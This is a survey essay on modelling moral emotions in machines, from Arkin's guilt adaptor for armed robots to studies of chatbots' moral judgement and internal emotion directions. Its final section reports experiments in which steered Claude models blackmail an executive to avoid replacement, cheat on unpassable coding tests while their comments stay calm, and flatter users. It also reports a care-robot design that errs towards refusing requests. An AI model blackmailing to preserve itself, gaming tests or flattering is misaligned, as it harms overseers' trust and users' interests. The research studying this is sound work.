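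Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, went further and put a Kantian question into the score itself. They used a formula that the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull published in 2013 for an agent called *homo moralis*:

score = (1 − *κ*) × expected payoff + *κ* × payoff if the other player did the same

Here *κ* (kappa) is the weight on the question "What if everyone did that?", and both payoffs are the agent's own. At a *κ* of 0, the formula describes *Homo economicus*. With the payoffs from the 2025 study, an agent with a *κ* of 0.5 cooperates even against an opponent who is certain to defect, because cooperating scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and defecting scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. With the same payoffs, an agent cooperates whenever its *κ* is above one third, whatever it expects the other player to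 do.

Lu and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-4o on 400 worked examples of this reasoning, with *κ* at 0.5, and another on 400 examples of selfish reasoning. Both sets used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. The selfish copy never returned cooperation. The moral copy returned it 89% of the time, but cooperated with a defector only 6% of the time. The formula contains no anger, though the result resembles a person who is kind to friends and angry with cheats. If everyone followed the plan "cooperate first, and return cooperation", nobody would ever meet a defector, so the Kantian term has no bearing on how to treat one, and self-interest favours defecting.

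In one game, the moral copy returned cooperation only 32% of the time. Two cooperators got 45 points each, while a player who betrayed a cooperator got 90 and left the victim with 10. If everyone betrayed whoever cooperated first, each player would get 90 half the time and 10 the other half. That averages 50, more than the 45 from cooperating, so betrayal passes the formula's test. Kant would almost certainly have disagreed, because his test asks whether one could will that everyone act on the same principle, not what one would earn if they did. The formula is closer to the view of utilitarians who judge general rules by their results. When Lu and colleagues gave the moral copy dilemmas about self-driving cars, it favoured saving the larger number, which is the standard utilitarian answer.

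Even when both theories are turned into rewards, they can still favour different actions. In Chicken, one of the four new games in the 2025 study, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get nothing, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Defecting on a cooperator gives a total of 5 points, compared with 4 for cooperating, so the utilitarian reward favours it and the deontological reward penalises it. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both theories favour cooperating with a cooperator. Tennant and colleagues trained their models only on that game, which helps to explain why the utilitarian model learned to cooperate everywhere.

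### Can a ranking of outcomes express any duty?

Some philosophers think the difference between the two theories is smaller than it seems. James Dreier argued in 1993 that practically any moral theory can be restated as a form of consequentialism by ranking outcomes suitably. A duty not to betray people, for example, becomes a ranking that places outcomes with a betrayal below those without one.

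If the ranking simply prefers fewer betrayals, I should betray one person to stop two other people from betraying others, which the duty forbids. The ranking must therefore be relative to the agent, so that *my* betrayals count for more. The deontological reward already has this feature, since the agent loses points only for its own defections. But a learner adds up its penalties over time, so it would betray one cooperator today to avoid betraying two next week. A strict deontologist would refuse, so to match her verdict, the ranking must treat my betraying someone *now* as the worst outcome.

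Critics object that the method can make any theory count as consequentialist, so we learn nothing about a theory by calling it that. They also argue that the method gets the explanation backwards. The outcome in which I betray you ranks low only because betrayal is wrong, so whoever writes the ranking must already know the duty.

Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that the method cannot capture some theories. For example, some theories allow tragic choices, where every available act is wrong. A ranking of the available outcomes always has something at the top, so it counts at least one act as right.

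The restatement mostly works for a designer who cares only about verdicts, and she can use whichever form is easier to program. It works less well for moral emotion, because a tragic choice leaves a carer with a moral remainder that is not represented in a ranking that puts his choice at the top.

A penalty also contains no information about why it was given. In the 2025 experiment, the deontological model lost 3 points for betraying a cooperator and 6 for giving an answer other than the two permitted moves. The larger penalty was for a formatting error, so the penalties can't be equated with guilt.

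### A number called guilt

None of these experiments measured an emotion. Lu and colleagues came closest by fitting the behaviour of people and models to a formula that combines the Kantian term with the inequity-aversion terms for envy and guilt. The guilt value was 0.24 for people and 0.61 for GPT-4o before any extra training, because GPT-4o cooperated far more than people do. Lu and colleagues warn that such numbers summarise behaviour and have no direct psychological meaning. The moral copy, for example, had a guilt value of 0.44 because Kantian training made it choose as a guilty agent would, even though the formula behind its training examples set guilt to zero.

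The other experiments recorded moves, answers to dilemmas and changes in people's opinions. A test for something closer to guilt would look at what an agent does after it betrays someone. Researchers could let the agent give some of its points to the victim, and check whether it gives more when it chose the betrayal than when the computer forced the move. Neither of Tennant and colleagues' moral rewards would give it a reason to hand over points. The utilitarian reward depends on the total, which a transfer leaves unchanged, and the deontological penalty doesn't depend on whether the agent makes amends.

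## Can a modelled emotion join rules and utilities in one machine?

Arkin's ethical governor can stop his armed robot from firing, but it does nothing when a permitted shot goes wrong. Arkin and Patrick Ulam therefore added a second component, the ethical adaptor, which keeps a running total for guilt and removes options as the total rises. The robot's behaviour then depends on prohibitions, a comparison of outcomes and a modelled emotion.

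### A running total of guilt

Arkin and colleagues took their arithmetic from a model of human guilt that Smits and De Boeck published in 2003. It gives the probability *P* that a particular person feels guilty in a particular situation:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* × (*β* − *θ*)

Here *β* is the situation's power to induce guilt, *θ* is the person's threshold for feeling it, and *a* is a weight for the situation. When *β* equals *θ*, the chance of guilt is one half. If *a* is 1 and *β* is 2, someone with a threshold of 1 has a 73% chance of feeling guilty, and someone with a threshold of 3 has a 27% chance. *β* is a weighted sum of components, plus a constant. The model describes guilt in terms of seeing oneself as responsible, seeing that one has violated a norm, thinking badly of oneself, worrying about the deed and wanting to make up for it.

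The robot needs an amount of guilt rather than a probability, so the adaptor uses only the right-hand side:

guilt added = *a* × (*β* − *θ*)

The components changed too. In the robot, *β* adds up deaths on its own side, civilian deaths, civilian deaths beyond what the target's importance justified, and damage to buildings beyond the same limit. The adaptor works like this:

1. Before the robot fires, the governor estimates the harm to civilians and buildings.
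2. Afterwards, the robot estimates the harm that actually occurred, using its sensors and reports from people nearby.
3. If the actual harm exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the adaptor calculates the guilt and adds it to the total. Criticism from a human operator can also add guilt.
4. Each class of weapon has its own limit, and the most destructive class has the lowest. When the total passes a limit, the robot loses that class for the rest of the mission. At the maximum it loses all its weapons, though it can still do jobs such as reconnaissance.

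The total cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

In a published simulation, a robot helicopter predicted that its first attack would cause no civilian deaths and no excessive damage. The attack killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. The mission was of medium importance, which set *a* at 0.75, and the weights were 1 for each civilian death, 50 for excess deaths and 25 for excess damage. The calculation subtracts no threshold:

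0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The maximum was 100, so the robot lost only its bombs, the most destructive of its three classes of weapon. Its second attack also killed more civilians than the robot had predicted. The total reached the maximum, so the robot lost its other weapons too.

Arkin and colleagues say they chose the weights arbitrarily, to show that the method works. They also say that "guilt" is only the name of a variable, and that the robot feels nothing.

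### Guilt or lost confidence?

The two deaths contribute only 1.5 of the 57.75 points. The other 56.25 come from harm beyond what the target justified, which the simulation counts as one step for deaths and one for damage. If the robot had predicted both deaths correctly, and the governor had rated the target important enough to justify them, the adaptor would have added nothing unless a human complained. Yet a pilot who knew that two civilians would die might well feel worse than one who didn't.

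The robot's guilt also rises less when the mission is more important. For the most important missions, *a* is 0.5, so the same attack would add 38.5 points. Two such attacks would bring the total to 77, leaving the robot armed. In the simulated mission, two would bring the total to 115.5 and disarm the robot. People also feel less guilty about harm done in a good cause, sometimes rightly, but the importance of the cause doesn't reduce what they owe the victims' families.

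Replacing the components removed responsibility from the calculation. If somebody on the ground gave the robot false information, its guilt would rise as much as if it had been careless. Repair is missing too, since the robot doesn't apologise or help anyone it has hurt. Arkin and colleagues mention another model, by Amodio and others, that includes repair. In that model, someone who realises he has wronged a person becomes less keen to deal with her until he gets a chance to put things right, and then becomes keener.

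The adaptor reproduces the caution that follows guilt. A surgeon who unexpectedly loses two patients in a week should probably stop operating until somebody has looked into it, even if she did nothing wrong. The robot stops in much the same way. Harm it took part in raises an internal variable that changes what it does later, whether or not anyone blames it. This meets part of the standard for a functional match, although the variable behaves more like lost confidence in one's own predictions than like guilt. For an armed robot, lost confidence is a good reason to stop. The robot also couldn't keep firing by predicting more harm to avoid guilt, because a higher estimate makes the governor more likely to block the shot.

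Arkin and colleagues also planned, but had not built, a review after each mission that could turn the causes of the robot's guilt into new prohibitions. This would resemble a person resolving never to do something again.

*Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots*, by Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen, reuses the formula in a plan for a robot to help people with Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen a patient's face so much that caregivers think she is cold or apathetic. The robot would track what she feels and convey it to the caregiver through words, gestures and how close it stands. Its "empathy" would be *a* × (*β* − *θ*), with *a* now measuring how much the situation calls for empathy. The formula transfers easily because little in it is specific to any one emotion. A weighted sum minus a threshold could equally represent gratitude, or a bodily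 state such as seasickness, depending on what the designer puts into the sum.

### Emotion as referee

In the adaptor, guilt restricts a robot that already has rules. A later proposal gives emotion a larger role. In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) describe a robot that gets separate recommendations from utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and Ross's list of duties. When these conflict, a component called the arbiter chooses between them, and moral emotions bias its choice. *Kantian one day, Consequentialist the next*, a short philosophical defence of the idea, presents it as a way around disagreement over which moral theory is correct.

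The team chose two situations in which a robot might kindly deceive someone. In one, it plays a game with a child and could lose on purpose. In the other, it helps an older adult practise sorting her pills and could hide her mistakes to spare her frustration. Suppose she has put three pills in the wrong compartments and is close to tears. A Kantian module would have the robot tell her the truth. A utilitarian module might have it praise her and correct the box later, if she would otherwise give up. Ross's duties give reasons for both choices. If the robot estimates that she is very frustrated, this could lead the arbiter to choose the kind lie.

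The robot would reason from stored cases rather than from the theories themselves. To build these cases, Arkin and colleagues planned to ask ethics experts what each theory recommends in a range of situations, and to ask 100 to 200 ordinary people what they would do. The robot would then find the case most like its present situation and adapt the answer. The emotions it would consider are largely those of the people around it, such as the older adult's shame or frustration, which it would estimate with the adaptor's formula.

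The idea gets some support from Koenigs and colleagues' patients, who knew the norms but seemed to lack the feeling that helps others choose between them. In Greene's theory, however, emotion produces one of the two competing answers, so an arbiter that copied human emotion might favour one theory much of the time. It could also favour the wrong one. For example, the older adult is likely to be most upset when she makes the most mistakes, which is also when lying to her about her pills is most dangerous. The designer would also have to decide which emotion should favour which theory, and that is the moral choice the arbiter was meant to avoid.

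Penn State's description of the resulting project, *Do the Right Thing*, promised that researchers would create and test such a robot. According to Georgia Tech, the grant ran from February 2019 to December 2022. The team went on to publish surveys and a case-based design. For *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022), the researchers asked ordinary adults what the robot should do in the two situations, and asked experts to apply formal theories to the same situations. When the older adult and the child were both performing badly, most of the theories and the ordinary adults' answers favoured caution about deceiving the older adult, because mistakes with pills are risky.

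If most theories agree about the risky case, the arbiter is needed less there than the design suggests. An and Du likewise found that three theories gave different answers in only a quarter of their dilemmas. The surveys did not test whether using an emotion to choose between theories works well when they conflict, and no published experiment seems to have done so.

### Guilt among agents that copy success

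Guilt puts an agent at a disadvantage, so machines with guilt might not last long among machines without it. Pereira, Han, Lenaerts and a colleague studied this in 2017 with evolutionary game theory, in which agents play a game repeatedly and tend to copy the strategies of more successful agents. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) extended the work.

Their agents represent guilt with a counter, a threshold and a cost. The counter starts at 0 and rises by 1 after each wrong act. When it reaches the threshold, the agent can lower it by apologising or punishing itself, which costs *γ* (gamma) points each time. Unlike the total in Arkin's adaptor, this counter can go down. The 2023 study compared agents that feel guilty after a single defection with agents that never do.

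Suppose two agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both get 1 point if they both cooperate and nothing if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. One kind of agent defects in the first round, loses *γ* points to guilt, and cooperates from then on. When two of these agents meet, each scores 9 − *γ*. When one meets an agent that always defects and feels no guilt, it scores −9 − *γ* and the defector scores 18. This kind of guilt dies out in a population where everyone plays everyone else.

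A more selective guilt can survive. Cimpeanu and colleagues describe agents with "social guilt", who feel guilty towards partners who have done no wrong or who feel guilty themselves. Such an agent feels no guilt towards a remorseless defector and keeps defecting, so neither scores anything. Finding out what a partner feels further reduces the agent's payoff. Without that reduction, a single socially guilty agent would have a better chance of taking over a large population of defectors than a single defector would have of taking over a large population of socially guilty agents, as long as *γ* was below 9.

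The guilt penalty, *γ*, also has to be about the right size. Each further defection gains an agent 1 point, whatever its partner does. If *γ* is below 1, the agent does better to keep defecting and take the penalty every time, much as some parents at the Israeli day-care centres paid the fine and came late. If *γ* is well above 1, agents that always cooperate do better than guilty ones, because they never incur the penalty. These cooperators spread, and defectors then exploit them. When every agent played every other, cooperation was most common with *γ* close to 1.

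Guilt did better when agents played only their neighbours. On a grid of 900 agents, each with four neighbours, it survived over a much wider range of costs. Even unselective guilt became common on networks with a few very well-connected agents, provided that cooperation was profitable enough. Guilty and cooperative agents clustered there and gained from one another, which protected them from defectors.

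These agents don't acquire guilt from experience, and it is only a number the program subtracts from their score. The models show under what conditions a habit of making amends can persist even though it lowers an agent's score. The condition on social guilt is morally odd, though, because someone who hurts a person who has also behaved badly and isn't sorry may still owe that person an apology.

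### Learning from a cry of pain

A designer chose the weights of 50 and 25 in Arkin's simulation. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) propose in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* that a robot learn how bad an act is from other people's reactions. In their main example, the robot sees one person hit another and hears the victim cry out. It then lowers the value it attaches to hitting, as if it had hit someone itself and got that reaction.

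The robot's own emotions are based on hope, fear, relief and frustration. Hope and relief count as positive and the other two as negative, so the program can reduce an emotional state to a single value. After an event, the new value is the value of what happened minus the value of what the robot expected. This difference resembles the prediction errors that Broekens and colleagues treat as joy and distress.

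Suppose the robot drops a plate and expects a scolding worth −4. If nobody scolds it, the new value is 0 − (−4) = 4, which is relief. If it expects praise worth 3 and gets none, the value is 0 − 3 = −3, which is frustration. In this account, shame is the expectation of social punishment such as contempt, and pride is the expectation of praise. The robot uses these values to choose what to do, as Cushman's model-free learner does.

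Reactions alone would mislead the robot, so Balkenius and colleagues would have it work out who caused what, remember which actions lead to which outcomes, and infer what people are trying to do. With experience, it could tell a playful punch from a malicious one. They would also base its values on the needs of its simulated body. They believe these abilities would lay the foundation for robots that feel guilt and compassion, but their paper is an outline and does not report on a working robot.

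This design is closer than the adaptor to how people seem to acquire an aversion to harm, and it responds to victims rather than to errors of prediction. But shame that consists in expecting punishment gives a robot no reason to behave well when nobody will find out, so the lowered value of hitting would have to restrain it instead. Watching people can also teach a robot the wrong lesson. Balkenius and colleagues point out that people who see someone get hit sometimes think less of the attacker and sometimes think less of the victim. They also cite a 1961 experiment in which children who had watched an adult attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves.

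### Copying a good teacher

One way to keep a robot from learning from bullies is to choose whom it copies. Mabaso (2020), in *Robots are not ethical like people*, proposes basing ethical robots on exemplarism, a form of virtue ethics that explains moral concepts by pointing to admirable people. A designer can pick out a kind person without being able to define kindness, which partly answers McDowell's doubt that anyone could write down what such a person knows.

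Mabaso's example is Robo-teacher, a robot that teaches a class and can reprimand pupils. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when the robot cannot see everything that matters. The robot keeps a probability for each hidden possibility, updates these probabilities from what it senses, and picks the action with the best expected reward over time. For example, if a pupil keeps interrupting, the robot might assign a 60% probability that he is showing off and 40% that he is upset. If a reprimand is worth 5 in the first case and −10 in the second, its expected value is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1. If asking him what is wrong is worth 1 in either case, the robot would ask him instead.

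With this method, a robot inspired by virtue ethics still maximises a score. The exemplar can help a designer decide what deserves a high score, but somebody must turn the example into numbers. Arkin and colleagues also worry that the robot may pick up the biases of the exemplar's culture, and say it is unclear how it would apply what it has learned to new situations. Stenseke (2025) also proposes a framework based on virtue in *How to build nice robots*, and argues that designers should work "bottom-up" from the human practice in which the machine will operate. A robot nurse would then learn from good nursing rather than from goodness in general, which should make new situations less of a problem.

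Virtue ethicists usually expect a good person to have the right feelings as well as do the right things. A robot that copies a kind teacher's actions would also need, to match the function of her compassion, some state that makes it notice the next unhappy pupil, even one she never dealt with.

### The promise and the fall, with guilt added

Suppose the home-care robot now has rules, outcome scores and a version of Arkin's adaptor. It also estimates its patient's emotions and uses them to settle conflicts between the rules and the scores. If her fear of losing her home is reasonable, the rules and the scores both favour promising to keep her first fall secret, so there is no conflict to settle. If her fear is irrational, they conflict, because the rules require the robot to try to change her mind while the scores still favour the promise.

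Her fright would tip the arbiter towards promising, because a promise would calm her. Compassion also inclined the human carer to promise, but his unease about what might happen held him back. A robot with compassion but no anticipation of guilt would promise too easily. The designer therefore needs to model at least two emotions and include a way to settle conflicts between those emotions.

When she falls again and is hurt, she may ask for strong painkillers. *Good Things Come in Trees* (Tuttösí, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an untested design for a home robot that handles decisions like this. The robot tags knives as dangerous and puts medicines with a risk of overdose in a separate class. These tags imitate the quick bad feeling that makes a person hesitate before handing a knife to a child. A request for a medicine in that class starts a four-hour period of stricter checks. The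 robot also rates how pleasant and how intense the user's emotion is. It refuses most risky requests from someone who is extremely angry, and adds checks for someone who is deeply sad, because of the risk of suicide.

Tuttösí and colleagues tell designers to err on the side of caution, since an average user can fetch the object without the robot's help. An injured woman on the floor can't fetch it and would be left in pain if the robot refused. The care robot should call the ambulance, tell the crew what she has asked for and let them decide.

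The adaptor then compares the actual harm with the prediction. The robot had put the chance of a serious fall at 20% and the harm of one at 60, so the predicted harm was 0.2 × 60 = 12. The actual harm was 60, which is 48 more. With *a* at 0.75, a weight of 1 and no threshold, the robot's guilt rises by 36. If the designer has set a limit of 30 for promises about the patient's health, the robot can no longer make such promises without asking a nurse. This is closer to the human carer's new caution than the behaviour of either simpler robot, since both would have made the promise again.

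But the adaptor would suit a care robot badly if it were copied unchanged. Even if the 20% estimate is right, about one such promise in five will end in a serious fall, and the robot will become guilty through bad luck. The guilt total only rises, and care can last for years, whereas a military mission is short. After three such falls the total would pass 100, and the robot would lose every option that the adaptor controls. A weapon is usually safer when it does less, but a care robot that stopped lifting its patient or bringing her meals would hurt her. The designer should therefore let guilt withdraw only options that somebody else can take over.

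The robot's guilt also has to decrease. As in the evolutionary models, the designer could let the robot reduce its guilt by making amends, for example by apologising to the patient and explaining to her daughter why nobody told her about the first fall. If the robot decided when it had done enough, it could clear its guilt with a few polite sentences. A nurse or the daughter could decide instead, much as Arkin's robot had to wait for a review or an operator to get its weapons back.

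The apology may sound no more sincere than before, but the daughter can check that the robot now refuses to keep a fall secret on its own authority, which is better evidence that something has changed. Her mother will notice the refusals too, and may stop telling the robot when she falls.

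## How close do language models come?

Arkin picked the weights for his robot's guilt by hand. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no hand-picked weights for guilt. It learns from human writing, including stories, letters and quarrels full of guilt, pity and resentment. It can therefore write a remorseful apology that no designer scripted, though it is hard to tell whether anything like remorse produced it.

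### How a chatbot gets its morals

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. First, the model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, which already requires some grasp of emotion. For example, to continue a story about a man who has forgotten his mother's birthday, the model has to predict what a guilty person would do.

Next, people compare pairs of replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second program learns to give each reply a score that fits their choices, typically with this formula:

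chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula predicts that 73% of raters will choose A. The developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This method is utility-based, but the score measures what raters like rather than anyone's well-being. Raters' emotions also affect the score, since someone who winces at a callous reply will mark it down.

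Some developers also use written principles. In 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a method in which a model judges replies against a list of principles, and its judgements replace some of the human ratings, so the rules become part of a score. The company's current guidance, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), mostly favours good judgement over strict rules, apart from a few "hard constraints" that Claude must never break. It raises the concern that a model may learn a broad lesson from a narrow rule. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when somebody raises an emotional topic might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person.

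Training turns rules and scores into habits, so the finished model can answer a question without looking up a rule or adding up anyone's welfare. This gives it more in common with Cushman's model-free learner than with MedEthEx or Jeremy. Tennant and colleagues' moral rewards also worked on a language model in this way. Developers can still add a filter or written instructions, but most of a chatbot's moral behaviour comes from its trained habits.

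### Sixty trials of four chatbots

In *Crocodile Tears*, a Harvard working paper from December 2025, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu gave chatbots a test of moral sensitivity that psychologists had designed for people. The test contains three kinds of choice. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against profit. A routine trade-off involves two ordinary values, such as higher pay and a shorter commute. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, as when the head of a company can afford to make a factory safer or to reduce its pollution, but not both. People find tragic choices the hardest and taboo choices the easiest.

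The researchers registered their predictions in advance. In April 2025 they ran the test 15 times each on GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 90B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Trade-off | Average difficulty rating | Chose first option | Undecided | Chose second option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine | 4.93 | 26 | 31 | 3 |
| Tragic | 4.69 | 52 | 6 | 2 |

The chatbots, like people, rated taboo choices as much easier than the other two kinds. GPT-4o ranked all three in the same order as people did in 13 of its 15 trials, while Claude did so in only one. People split about evenly on tragic choices, but the chatbots nearly always favoured the option that protected people from immediate danger. Hubbard and colleagues compare this to crocodile tears, because the chatbots rate the decision as hard but make the same one almost every time.

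That may be too harsh. Fifteen runs of one chatbot are more like asking one person fifteen times than asking fifteen people, and someone who always put workers' lives first could still find the choice painful. The chatbots also hedged, averaging 1.48 for taboo choices and 2.65 for tragic ones on a sliding scale whose midpoint seems to have been 4. Still, the agreement among models from four companies is striking. Kidd calls their ambivalence "purely superficial" in the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?*, though he also describes the chatbots as outdated.

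### When people disagree

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots' moral verdicts with those of a whole population. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. They reworded the posts so that models could not simply recall them, then asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given.

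The models agreed with the forum when its members were nearly unanimous, but did much worse when opinion was divided. Across all the dilemmas, the best single models (GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini) differed from people by an average of 25 percentage points in how often they called the behaviour acceptable. On the most divisive dilemmas, the gap for GPT models was about 34 points. For example, if half the forum approved, a GPT model might approve 84% of the time. The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common made up 35.2%. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% for the models and 5.5% for people.

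Preference training may be partly responsible for how consistently chatbots answer. If 60% of raters prefer reply A, A gets the higher score, and a chatbot trained to maximise the score will give A almost every time. This doesn't make the chatbot a worse moral agent than a person, since a decent person would also answer consistently. But many people consult the same few chatbots, so they will hear the majority's view far more often than they would from one another.

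In 2025, Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but they favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did when a moral rule conflicted with a greater benefit. In a second study, most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. A model with this bias might answer "no" to both "Should I tell her daughter?" and "Should I keep this from her daughter?"

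The researchers compared models with and without chatbot training and concluded that this training probably caused both biases. If rewording the question reverses a model's reluctance, that reluctance can't be an aversion to a particular act, like people's aversion to pushing a man off a bridge, even if it often produces the same verdict.

Emotional language also affects models' verdicts. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that compassion shifted verdicts more than any other positive emotion and made the models more lenient. GPT-5.1's verdicts changed the least of the models tested. Compassion makes people more lenient too, but a model can reproduce that pattern by learning how people write about those they pity.

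### Who wrote this sympathetic reply?

Chatbots do best at the outward expression of emotion. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) asked 556 people, across four experiments, to judge written replies to someone's good or bad news. Participants rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate than those written by trained crisis-line workers or by people selected for the quality of their replies. This held even when participants knew which replies came from a machine.

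The readers in these experiments judged sympathy for someone else, whereas Rubin and colleagues (2025) had people describe their own emotional experiences. Participants then received AI-written replies labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. Participants who suspected that the "human" had used AI also gave lower ratings. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Many participants preferred to hear from a person when they wanted emotional engagement.

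These results are compatible. GPT-4's replies were worded well enough to beat the human replies even when labelled as AI, but the label still made people value them less. Differences in wording can't explain that effect, since Rubin and colleagues used AI replies under both labels. A friend's sympathetic message shows that the friend spent time on us and was perhaps moved by our trouble, while the same message from a chatbot shows neither. By the behavioural standard, then, a chatbot can match or exceed human compassion in a single written reply, but many recipients want something more than the behaviour.

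### Turning up "desperate"

Researchers have to look at a model's internal state to find out whether anything inside it works like an emotion. At each word, this state is a long list of numbers, and a concept often corresponds to a direction, a pattern in which some numbers rise and others fall together. Researchers can measure how far the state points in that direction, or they can use steering, which means pushing the state further that way and seeing what the model does.

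Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, applied both methods to their company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", without naming the emotion. They then averaged the model's internal states over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions, which gave one direction per emotion.

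These directions respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller and feeling great, the "terrified" direction was more active at a dose of 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000. The "angry" direction became active while Claude considered a request to get young, poor gamblers to spend more. That resembles moral anger in Haidt's sense, because Claude had no stake in the matter. But this observation comes from one conversation and doesn't show that the anger caused anything.

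The steering experiments do test cause and effect. In one, Claude played an email assistant called Alex, who learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, Claude blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering it slightly towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering it equally towards "calm" lowered it to zero. The team had to use an early version of the model, because the finished one too often recognised the scenario as a test and didn't resort to blackmail.

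In another experiment, Claude had to write programs for tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated in about 5% of attempts when the researchers pushed it strongly away from "desperate", and in about 70% when they pushed it strongly towards "desperate". In one example, Claude's comments on its own code stayed calm and professional while it cheated.

Two results bear more closely on moral emotion. Pushing Claude towards "loving" made it more likely to flatter people. When a user believed his paintings foretold disasters, Claude normally suggested he was remembering the hits and forgetting the misses, but with the push it encouraged him to think of his painting as a gift. Pushing Claude away from "nervous" led to more blackmail and fewer moral reservations about it. Unease restrained the human carer in a similar way.

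Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions", but do not claim that Claude feels anything or that the states work as human emotions do. They also found no lasting mood. A person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas these directions track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. Claude can still look back at earlier parts of a conversation, which may serve some of the purposes of a lasting mood.

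Developers describe their models' emotional language differently. Anthropic suggests in its summary of *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* that models may naturally develop machinery that emulates parts of human psychology. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote in June 2025 that ChatGPT might apologise for a mistake because that is part of polite conversation, and that OpenAI wanted it to be warm without implying that it had an inner life.

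### Does the label fit the state?

Other groups have found similar directions in models that anyone can download. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) studied two small ones, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In Claude, the main difference among the emotion directions had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The best figures for the two small models were 0.76 and 0.83. The correlation with ratings of intensity was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) extends the comparison to a Gemma model without chatbot training. Both studies confirm that models organise emotion words much as people do, but neither steered a model, so they don't show whether the directions affect behaviour.

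Steering results can also be misleading. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) describes directions built for two rival ethical theories. Pushing a model along either direction raised or lowered its scores on both theories, and often produced the same reply word for word. Researchers could easily have credited each effect to the theory the direction was named after. This objection applies less to the results of Sofroniew and colleagues. Their "desperate" and "calm" directions had opposite effects, and "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effects don't come from emotion in general or from unpleasant emotion in general.

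*The Pain Axis* (2026) gives more reason for caution. Steering models along a "pain" direction made them choose options that harmed the user, other models or themselves. A creature in pain tries to make it stop, but the steered models chose relief less often than unsteered ones. The direction also became active when users insulted the model, yet without steering the model never picked the purely harmful option in 560 first choices. An internal state can therefore share an emotion's name, and change behaviour when researchers steer it, without doing what the emotion normally does.

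### Playing a character

One interpretation of these findings is that the model has learned how desperate characters behave and imitates them when it continues the text. If that is all it does, the same directions should represent emotions in any character, and a model told to play a callous assistant should stop showing guilt. Another interpretation is that the states perform some of the functions of an emotion. They should then respond to the assistant's own situation and change what it does, even when nothing in the text sounds emotional.

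Sofroniew and colleagues found evidence for both readings. The same directions represent the emotions of Claude, the user and people in stories, as the imitation reading predicts. But the "desperate" direction also increased cheating in code whose comments were calm. The researchers argue that the two readings are compatible, because a chatbot acts by playing a character. This seems right, since a model playing a desperate programmer, unlike an actor on stage, gives the user real code that doesn't work.

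In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think that "functional emotions" is too strong a term. They argue that an emotion both interprets a situation and reorganises how the mind deals with it. For example, fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and guilt motivates repair. They see some evidence of interpretation in Claude but not of reorganisation. They add that an emotion such as fear has no consistent signature in the human brain, so one stable "fear" direction in a model looks more like the concept of fear than fear itself.

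Goldenberg and Gross's second point is weaker than it looks, because Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over many stories, which gives one direction per emotion however much the individual cases vary. Goldenberg and Gross also assert that Claude's attention doesn't narrow, but the steering experiments measured what Claude chose and wrote, not its attention. They are still right about what is missing. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) similarly concludes that steering gives strong evidence that the states have effects, but not that they change appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act in the coordinated way an emotion does. Zare adds that an emotion can be appropriate or inappropriate to its situation, and that the steering results provide no standard for judging which it is.

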